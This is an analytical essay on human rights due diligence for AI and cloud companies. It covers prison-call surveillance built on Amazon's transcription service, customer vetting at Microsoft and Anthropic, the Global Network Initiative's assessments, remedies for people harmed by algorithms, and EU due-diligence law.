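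According to the report, due diligence must continue for as long as the product is in use, with new techniques for measuring effects where the old ones fail. The COMPAS study shows what this can involve. ProPublica needed a public records request, two years of outcomes, and court files that it matched to scores by name and date of birth. Nearly 4% of the matches in a sample were wrong. A vendor could arrange better access to data in its contracts, but it would still have to wait for the outcomes while courts kept using the scores. That wait is a strong reason to test on past cases first. Such a test would reveal differences in error rates between groups, but not changes in judges' behavior.

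Generative AI makes forecasting even harder. Raso and colleagues studied only systems that take over decisions from people, each in a known field. A model that answers questions, writes software and drafts letters has no single field and so no single baseline. An assessor can still apply the two steps to particular uses. An asylum seeker who could otherwise see a good lawyer is worse off relying on a chatbot that makes mistakes. Someone with no other help may be better off with the same chatbot, but one invented detail could ruin their asylum claim, and the company would still have to address that risk.

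Baselines also go out of date. In 2018 Raso and colleagues expected automated content moderation to harm free expression, because the software made more errors than human reviewers and could detect only the kinds of content it was trained to recognize. They foresaw that lower error rates could reverse their finding. Current language models can apply a written policy to many kinds of content, so an assessor in 2026 would have to redo the comparison, quite possibly with an older AI system as the baseline.

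Leading developers now routinely test new models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behavior before release. These tests provide some of the evidence that Raso and colleagues thought a company could gather before launch, but they start with what the model does, whereas the procedure in the National Academies' proceedings starts with people's rights. If a test finds that a model gives wrong legal advice in 3% of cases, the assessor still has to find out who relies on the advice and how a wrong answer harms them.

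## Judging and limiting a company's part in its customers' misuse

A company that rents out computing power or ready-made AI tools may have no contact with the people its services harm, because its customers build and run the products that cause the harm. In *With Great (Computing) Power Comes Great (Human Rights) Responsibility*, Krishnamurthy (2022) asks what such a company should do under the UN Guiding Principles, and offers his answers as initial thoughts.

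He focuses on two kinds of cloud service. An infrastructure service provides raw computing power, storage and networking, which customers set up as they please. A platform service adds ready-made tools, such as transcription or face recognition, that customers can combine into applications without much expertise. He compares the providers to contractors for a university cafeteria. The infrastructure contractor builds and maintains the kitchen, while the platform contractor also supplies sauces and sliced vegetables so that less skilled cooks can make good meals. He leaves aside finished online software such as Gmail, which other researchers had already studied.

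### Three cases

LEO Technologies, a California company, sells jails and prisons a system called Verus, which uses Amazon's transcription service to turn inmates' phone calls into text and then searches the text for keywords. Krishnamurthy writes that a few years earlier this would have taken a sophisticated intelligence service. By January 2022, according to LEO's website, Verus had transcribed more than 107 million conversations. In November 2026, AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for cloud software, listed Verus at only $0.08 a minute, or $48,000 for 600,000 minutes of calls.

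Suffolk County, New York, scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month. The investigation on which the case is based, Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski's *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, reports that the county monitored more than 2.5 million calls in about a year and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", about one for every 26,000 calls. County officials credit Verus with preventing suicides and solving violent crimes. But Verus also flagged a call in which an inmate told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak. In Calhoun County, Alabama, officials looked for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use them to fight lawsuits.

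US courts let prisons listen to calls to maintain safety and fight crime. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from LEO Technologies*, LEO defends itself by saying that both people on a call hear an announcement that the facility is recording and monitoring it. That reasonably answers a complaint about secret listening, but not one about searches that protect the jail's reputation.

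Krishnamurthy illustrates infrastructure services with his next case, Clearview AI, a small Manhattan company that sells face recognition to police forces. It collected more than 10 billion images of faces from social media, violating many countries' privacy laws. Krishnamurthy reasons that such a small firm must have rented its computing power, but he acknowledges that outsiders know little about its suppliers beyond some evidence that it stored data with Amazon.

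The last case is Google's decision, announced in December 2020, to build a data center in Saudi Arabia. Krishnamurthy discloses that he took part in advocacy about this decision as director of his Ottawa clinic. Storing data within a repressive government's reach risks giving that government access to it. Cloud companies build in more and more countries to reduce delays, keep backup copies, and comply with governments' growing demands that certain data be stored at home. Snapchat, a popular social network in the region, was to use the Saudi center, though its parent company said it would keep only public content there. Krishnamurthy points out that outsiders might never have known about Snapchat's plans if Google had not publicized them. People whose rights a cloud customer violates often cannot tell which provider to complain to.

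### How much computing Clearview needed

Krishnamurthy guesses that Clearview needed between a tenth and ten times as much computing as went into AlphaGo Zero, Google's system for playing the board game Go. His figure for AlphaGo Zero, 1,800 petaflop-days, matches the OpenAI estimate in iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

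The comparison is probably far too high. If a face recognition model performs 8 billion operations on each image, one pass over 10 billion images takes 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.93 petaflop-days, roughly a two-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The 8 billion is an assumption, but a bigger model would not change the conclusion much. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the example of an image recognition network that needs about 23 billion operations per image, which would raise the total to 2.6 petaflop-days.

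Training takes more computing because each image requires about three times the work of a single pass and developers usually go through the images repeatedly. Even so, Clearview would have had to train the smaller model on its entire collection about 65 times to reach a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's total. It had little reason to do so, because a developer can train a face recognition model on a much smaller set of labeled photographs and then run it once over the rest to make them searchable.

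A small company could have done one petaflop-day of computing on its own hardware. Ten graphics processors from around 2016, each rated at 10 trillion operations a second and running at a third of that speed, would have finished in about four weeks. Clearview is therefore a poor example of a firm that had to rent computing power. A provider has less leverage over a customer that could do the work itself, and a job this small would hardly stand out among the others a large provider runs.

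None of this would clear a provider that stored Clearview's photographs, because a company can be linked to a harm that would have happened without it. The argument is also much stronger for developers of the largest AI models, which need far more computing power than Clearview did.

### Where Amazon stands

Amazon's responsibility for remedy depends on whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. Krishnamurthy starts from Ruggie's later view that the two lie on a continuum. Where a company falls depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how well it tried to reduce it. Krishnamurthy adds specificity, which he takes from a later report. The closer the connection between a company's particular products and the harm, the more likely the company contributed to it.

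By this test, platform services tend to be closer to the harm than infrastructure services. Customers can use rented storage for almost anything, so its provider may have little idea what they are doing. A face recognition tool does more of the customer's work. It also has a narrower purpose, so its provider can work out in advance how customers might abuse it.

Krishnamurthy asks whether Amazon contributed to the harm done with Verus but does not decide, because there is no agreement on what the terms mean. Under Ruggie's factors, the case that Amazon contributed is fairly strong from late 2021 on. Without automatic transcription, jails could not search calls on this scale. Amazon had selected LEO as one of 35 companies worldwide for a public safety endorsement, so it had reason to know what Verus was for. Press reports later described the misuse, and Amazon had not responded to them when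 Krishnamurthy wrote. The Marshall Project (2025) found that Verus was still using Amazon's cloud and transcription services. Amazon may have set conditions privately, which would count in its favor.

On the other side, transcription has many harmless uses, and LEO and the jails both stand between Amazon and the prisoners, since LEO designed the product and jail officials decided what to search for. Amazon was probably only linked to the early searches for critics of a jail, which it had little reason to expect. But it probably would have contributed to any that continued after the reports if it did nothing to discourage them.

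### What providers should do

Krishnamurthy sets different tasks for each service, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft should do all of them because they sell both. A platform provider should review the risks of each tool and then of the tools in combination. Even 40 tools make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so a provider would have to start with the most dangerous. It should also consider limiting high-risk tools, such as face recognition, to vetted customers in countries that respect human rights and the rule of law. The condition about countries would probably not stop LEO, an American company with American jails as customers.

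He found few published reviews of this kind. In 2019, Google had a consultancy assess a celebrity-recognition tool before offering it to media companies. Microsoft assessed its AI technologies as a whole in 2017 and 2018, but he found no reviews of particular tools by Microsoft or Amazon. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions a more recent assessment of generative AI, which is also a whole class of technology rather than a particular tool.

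For infrastructure services, the main task is to assess a country before building there. Krishnamurthy found evidence that Google and Microsoft do this, but found no such evidence for Amazon. He adds that an assessment is meaningful only if the company acts on the results. Google still went into Saudi Arabia after its assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment changed anything about the project.

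Providers also need to know who their customers are. In 2022 almost anyone with a valid means of payment could open an account, and Krishnamurthy found no sign that the three companies screened customers for human rights risks. He suggests borrowing from the rules against financial crime, under which US banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a customer. Cloud companies probably already have systems for enforcing sanctions, which they could extend to cover a customer's country, industry, volume of use and choice of tools, and look closely only at the riskiest customers. Because they charge by use, they could also watch for usage patterns that suggest abuse, perhaps with machine learning.

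It is hard to know what signs of misuse to look for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* (2022) warns that there is no clear way to assess the part cloud services play in human rights abuses. Krishnamurthy calls for research into whether misuse can be detected automatically. Without known examples of abusive usage to learn from, automated detection would involve a lot of guesswork.

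A provider that finds a problem should use its leverage. Krishnamurthy believes that the big providers have plenty, because there are few of them and switching is expensive. LEO, for example, would have to reprogram much of Verus. The easiest way to apply leverage is through standard contracts, which only the largest customers can negotiate. In 2022 these contracts required customers to respect "the rights of others", a phrase that seems aimed at private rights such as copyright. Amazon's terms for face recognition went further and required training for police who used it in decisions affecting civil liberties. Krishnamurthy proposes that contracts could require customers to follow the provider's own human rights policy, carry out due diligence or remedy harm. But such terms deter only customers who think the provider might notice a breach.

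### Monitoring and privacy

Checking on customers can violate privacy too. The data in Verus are prisoners' conversations, so if Amazon read them to look for misuse, it would also be eavesdropping. Watching usage patterns, as Krishnamurthy suggests, is less intrusive but gives the provider less information. A 2025 dispute at Microsoft gives some idea of how much a provider can miss this way.

In May of that year Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of anyone using its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It had reviewed the matter itself and hired an outside firm. In August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft ordered a second review, led by a law firm. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees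 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

The investigators used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and emails, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services that supported parts of the newspaper's story. According to The Decoder, leaked documents put the Israeli military's data on Azure in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes, although it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. A provider can see such a total without reading any files, but cannot tell from it whether the files are intercepted calls. Microsoft's business records helped confirm the allegation but had not been enough to raise it, and Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information that the company's privacy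 commitments kept it from getting.

Customer screening would have worked better at the start, since a military intelligence unit would be on any list of high-risk customers. The company could then have asked what the unit planned to store before agreeing to store it. Microsoft has since promised a more effective human rights review before it signs national security contracts and given employees a new way to report concerns anonymously.

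The case also shows a limit of the specificity test, because what a provider does for a particular customer can matter more than the type of service. Storage is about the least specific service a cloud company sells, so under the test Microsoft should have been only remotely connected to the harm. But *The Guardian* reported that the unit got a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. If so, Microsoft had worked more closely with this customer than platform providers do with most of theirs.

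### Customers who can leave

Microsoft's leverage turned out to be weak. *The Guardian*, as quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Krishnamurthy's argument about switching costs applies mainly to platform services, where a customer has built its software around one provider's tools, but a customer can copy recordings to another company's servers without rewriting much software.

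LEO depends on Amazon more than the jails depend on LEO, so Amazon has a lot of leverage over LEO but much less over the people misusing the product. The Marshall Project reports that many of the large prison phone companies now include AI call monitoring in their services by default. If Amazon made LEO block searches for prisoners who complain about conditions, a sheriff who wanted those searches could look for another supplier.

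Providers should still use what leverage they have. Moving to another provider takes the customer time and money, and a provider that was contributing to the harm has to stop doing so whether or not another provider takes over. Similar contract terms at the three largest companies would also leave abusive customers with fewer alternatives. Those customers could still turn to Alibaba or Huawei, two Chinese providers whose growth abroad Krishnamurthy mentions as a subject for further research.

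### Vetting users of Claude Mythos 5.2

A provider that vets customers before giving them access can act before there is evidence of misuse. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. This resembles Krishnamurthy's proposal to keep high-risk tools for vetted customers, and Microsoft's decision resembles his advice on leverage, but there is no sign that either company drew on his article.

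Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work. The lowest, for defensive work, is open even to individuals who prove their identity. Companies that test other organizations' defenses by attacking them must show evidence of experience and can have up to 75 approved users. For the riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids, the limit is 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access from anyone who breaks its rules.

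The program also covers the customer's own customers, which is where the problem arose in the LEO case. Approval normally lets a company use the model only for its own security. The company needs separate approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let outsiders prompt the model directly. Under a similar rule, LEO would have had to explain Verus to Amazon before selling it to any jail.

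Anthropic monitors use more closely than Krishnamurthy proposed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some businesses object to having an outside company hold their data, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which automated software will check prompts and responses stored in a cloud account the customer controls. Anthropic will hold less data, but software will still examine everything the customer's staff type. The checks will work against a customer that misuses the model only if that customer cannot tamper with the records.

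The vetting concerns cybersecurity and biology, a small part of what a human rights assessment would cover. Software that searches prisoners' calls needs no hacking ability, so a company like LEO could try to build it on a model that requires no special approval, subject to the ordinary usage policy. Wider vetting need not be slow, since Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest level in two days. But a provider that extended vetting to surveillance would have to ask applicants whom they planned to watch and why, and be prepared to turn some down.

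## Outside checks on companies and remedies for those harmed

In impact assessments and customer screening, a company judges its own conduct, and the people it harms may never see the results. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) partly addresses this by having outside assessors examine technology companies. Krishnamurthy has worked with GNI in several roles, so he knows its methods firsthand.

### How GNI assesses companies

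The Global Network Initiative (GNI) grew out of a scandal over Yahoo's conduct in China. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website an official order to the press about the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped identify him, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were GNI's founding companies. The initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) dates the launch to 2008, but Krishnamurthy's article on cloud computing gives 2010.

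GNI's members are companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors*, its board has 12 seats for companies and 13 for the other groups, plus an independent chair and vice chair. So the companies cannot form a majority by themselves.

The companies make commitments about two rights, freedom of expression and privacy. For example, a member that receives a government demand for user data should obey national law. But if the law falls short of international standards, the company should try to limit the harm, such as by reading the demand narrowly or challenging it in court. Members also promise to carry out due diligence on risks to these rights.

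A new member company assesses itself after a year, and then an outside assessor examines it every two or three years. GNI accredits the assessors, but the company picks one and negotiates the cost. The assessor reviews the company's policies and procedures, then looks at how they worked in practice, typically in eight cases. GNI suggests that four of the cases concern government demands and at least two concern due diligence. Non-company members also propose cases, and the assessor has to explain why if any of theirs are left out.

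The company may draft most of the report, which the assessor then checks, partly by interviewing staff and reading internal documents. The company gets two chances to correct mistakes and remove confidential information. A committee of Global Network Initiative (GNI) members questions the company and the assessor and recommends a verdict to the board. The board decides whether the company is trying in good faith to keep its commitments and getting better at it. If not, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, the board can require corrective steps, put the company under special review or end its membership. The public sees only a report in which GNI combines the cases and makes most of them anonymous.

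The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is now in its fifth round of assessments, which began in 2024. GNI's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) covers the six companies that completed theirs in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The recommendations include setting up a human rights team under a senior director at Zoom and simplifying the human rights handbook at MTN, an African phone company, for local staff who are not experts. GNI will publish information about the 2026 assessments, including Microsoft's, in 2027. This may not show whether the assessor looked into Microsoft's work for the Israeli military.

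### Krishnamurthy's roles

Krishnamurthy joined the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016 and represented Harvard's Berkman Klein Center there until August 2018. He became an academic member in his own right in November 2020 and returned to the board in 2022. In GNI's *Vivek Krishnamurthy Joins GNI’s Academic Constituency* (2020), he said he was particularly interested in developing the assessments further. He was not on GNI's list of board members in March 2026, but its website still listed him as a member that May, with an outdated biography.

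Krishnamurthy had already worked on the assessments through his legal clinic, which developed a new framework for them after GNI began admitting device makers and telecom operators. Equipment makers don't typically receive government demands for user data, so a review of how they answer such demands would find little. GNI now encourages them to focus on risks from their products and on checking customers, especially governments, before a sale. Krishnamurthy later gave cloud companies similar advice about screening customers.

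His connection to GNI is relevant to the 2018 report, which came out a month after he left the board. Raso and colleagues find it "heartening" that many of the biggest AI developers have systems that trigger due diligence, and they cite GNI's eleven member companies at the time as their example. Membership shows that those companies made a promise and let outsiders check on it, but it is weak evidence that their due diligence prevented harm.

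### GNI's work on AI

Much of GNI's recent work concerns AI. In 2025 it launched a project with an Indian research center to bring underrepresented groups into AI governance, and that October it published a policy brief on government interventions in AI. It also held a members' call on those interventions, which Abdalla (2026) wrote up in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026, and then a second call on due diligence for AI agents. Most of this work is research, discussion and advocacy, but GNI's company assessments have also begun to cover AI. Zoom's assessment, for example, covered how the company assesses the privacy risks of its AI features.

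Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the 15 companies that GNI listed for assessment in the current round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are not on the list, so GNI's assessors will not examine Amazon's dealings with LEO Technologies, the company that searches prisoners' calls. GNI's commitments also do not cover many of the harms AI can cause. A risk score that sends the wrong people to jail affects their liberty and their right to a fair hearing, and a company could meet every GNI commitment without addressing either.

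### What a confidential assessment proves

These assessments are open to doubt because the company chooses its assessor, may draft much of the report and can keep confidential material out of it. The board judges effort rather than results. In the first Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments to include case reviews, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. GNI acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that claims of legal privilege had limited what the assessors could see. The board's heaviest penalty is expulsion, and companies can leave anyway. Vodafone refers to its "previous membership" in its *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment*.

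GNI replies that confidentiality makes the assessments better. Companies share information with assessors that they would not publish, and the board can discuss sensitive government demands in detail. The assessor must state whether the company provided enough information. GNI used to share the reports only with its board but now also shares them with its accountability committee. It admits that it cannot check all of the thousands of government demands a large company receives.

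There are good reasons to keep the cases secret. A company that described how it resisted a particular government's demand might endanger its local staff, and a human rights group that reads the full case can ask harder questions than a journalist who has only a press release. But outsiders still have to trust people who have promised not to reveal what they read. GNI could publish each assessor's statement about access to information and a list of earlier recommendations that the company has not carried out. It could usually publish both without revealing a case.

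Evidence from outside GNI is mixed. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on what they disclose, found that only three of 12 telecom companies published how many government orders they had received to shut down networks. Two of the three, MTN and Telenor, are GNI members, but companies that are already fairly open may be more likely to join. Ranking Digital Rights separately reviewed large technology companies and found that most did not regularly assess how enforcing their own rules and targeting advertising affected users' rights.

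### The loan applicant

Assessing a company's procedures does not help people the company has already harmed. Raso and colleagues argue that existing remedies, public and private, deal better with serious harm to a few people than with smaller harm to many. Their examples include compensation schemes that mining companies set up for victims of sexual violence, and procedures that let people in some countries ask technology companies to make them "forgotten" online. In each, an identifiable person can make a specific complaint.

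A person harmed by AI may not know there is anything to complain about. Raso and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whom seven lenders refuse and three accept. Some of the seven discriminated, but the applicant may not suspect it.

Some invented figures show how little evidence the applicant has. Suppose each of the ten lenders independently refuses 60% of people with this applicant's finances. If none of them discriminates, the chance of exactly seven refusals is 21%. If three of them refuse everyone from the applicant's ethnic group, the chance rises only to 29%. Seven refusals are therefore weak evidence of discrimination, and they do not show which lenders to sue.

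An applicant who did suspect something would still have to prove it. That would probably take an expert who could analyze the algorithm, which the lender may protect as a trade secret. The applicant also got a loan, so the loss might be only a higher interest rate. On a $10,000 loan over five years, paying 11% instead of 10% costs about $300 more, far less than an expert would charge. If thousands of people each lost even less than that, it is hard to imagine any of them bringing a claim. Raso and colleagues note that class actions and no-win, no-fee lawyers have not made the courts affordable for many victims.

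The lender is in a much better position to find out. Suppose it compares 1,000 applicants from the minority with 1,000 others whose finances are similar, and finds that it refused 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a million. The same records would convince a regulator or an outside researcher, and Raso and colleagues suggest that governments require or encourage AI companies to open their training data and outputs to external reviewers. A lender that found such a gap could also provide remedy by reconsidering every affected application, without waiting for complaints.

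Courts may do better in criminal cases, because the law sets out defendants' procedural rights in more detail than most other rights. But Raso and colleagues don't expect judges to always get these cases right. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing, and the US Supreme Court drew heavy criticism for declining to hear the defendant's appeal.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will probably make harm harder to trace. The loan applicant at least knows that ten lenders made decisions. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments in the Age of AI* (Yang, 2026) summarizes a GNI call at which Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law discussed agents that share data between services and pass tasks to other agents. Someone who agreed to the first use of their data may not have agreed to what a later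 agent does with it, and may struggle to identify or challenge any harm.

### Job losses and the role of government

Some harm is difficult to remedy because it is unclear what the company should have done differently. A company that replaces much of its staff with AI plainly burdens the right to work, for example, but Raso and colleagues think it is hard for the company to determine what, if anything, it should do about that. States only have to realize economic and social rights gradually, so it is hard to tell when a business has harmed one. When a UN committee gave examples of violations linked to business, every one was a state's failure to regulate.

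The same AI system can help some people and hurt others. Software that puts translators out of work may let a small exporter hire its first employees. Neither the translators nor the exporter chose the software company to decide between their interests. Raso and colleagues leave such choices to governments because voters can hold governments responsible for them. Governments can also tax the winners to pay for retraining or unemployment benefits, which no single company can do.

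This seems right about the overall distribution of gains and losses, but it does not settle what an employer owes the people it dismisses. A company would take the argument too far if it treated every job loss as a question for government, because it can still warn workers early, consult them and check that the cuts don't fall mainly on one group.

The argument also depends on governments acting. Raso and colleagues cite Richard Locke's research on labor rights in supply chains, which found that private programs depend heavily on strong public rules. They want governments to encourage due diligence and to provide redress where private complaint procedures cannot, including when governments themselves use algorithms. Redress for governments' own use may be the hardest to provide, because a county that searches prisoners' calls for critics of its jail has little reason to help those critics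 complain.

### Laws that require due diligence

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires very large companies to look for and address harm to human rights, but a revision approved in February 2026 greatly reduced the number of companies it covers. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They have until July 2029 to comply. The revision also removed a common EU rule on companies' liability for damages, so victims must rely on national law.

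The directive covers a company's suppliers and the businesses that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. It does not cover what customers do with a product, so the customer misuse that most concerned Krishnamurthy in 2022 is largely outside the law. Amazon, for example, could have to examine working conditions at the factories that make its servers, but not how jails use its transcription service.

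The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by placing a duty on the customer. From December 2, 2027, organizations that use certain AI systems will have to check the effects on people's rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The duty applies to lenders that use AI to score individuals' credit, so they would have to consider discrimination that applicants could not detect. Rijo also describes a method the European Commission has produced for EU-funded AI researchers. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average the results, so a small risk to one right does not offset a serious risk to another.

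Voluntary human rights work can make legal compliance easier. Google built the risk assessments required by the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, into procedures that its GNI commitments had helped shape. The Wikimedia Foundation based its first such assessment partly on a human rights impact assessment from 2020.

Requiring assessments by law could also make companies less candid. At a 2025 panel organized by GNI, participants broadly supported mandatory assessments for high-risk AI. But Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, GNI's Indian partner, suggested that companies may be more willing to identify problems when doing so carries no automatic penalty, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). To avoid discouraging candor, regulators could fine companies that skip the assessment or ignore its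 findings, and go easier on those that report problems and fix them.
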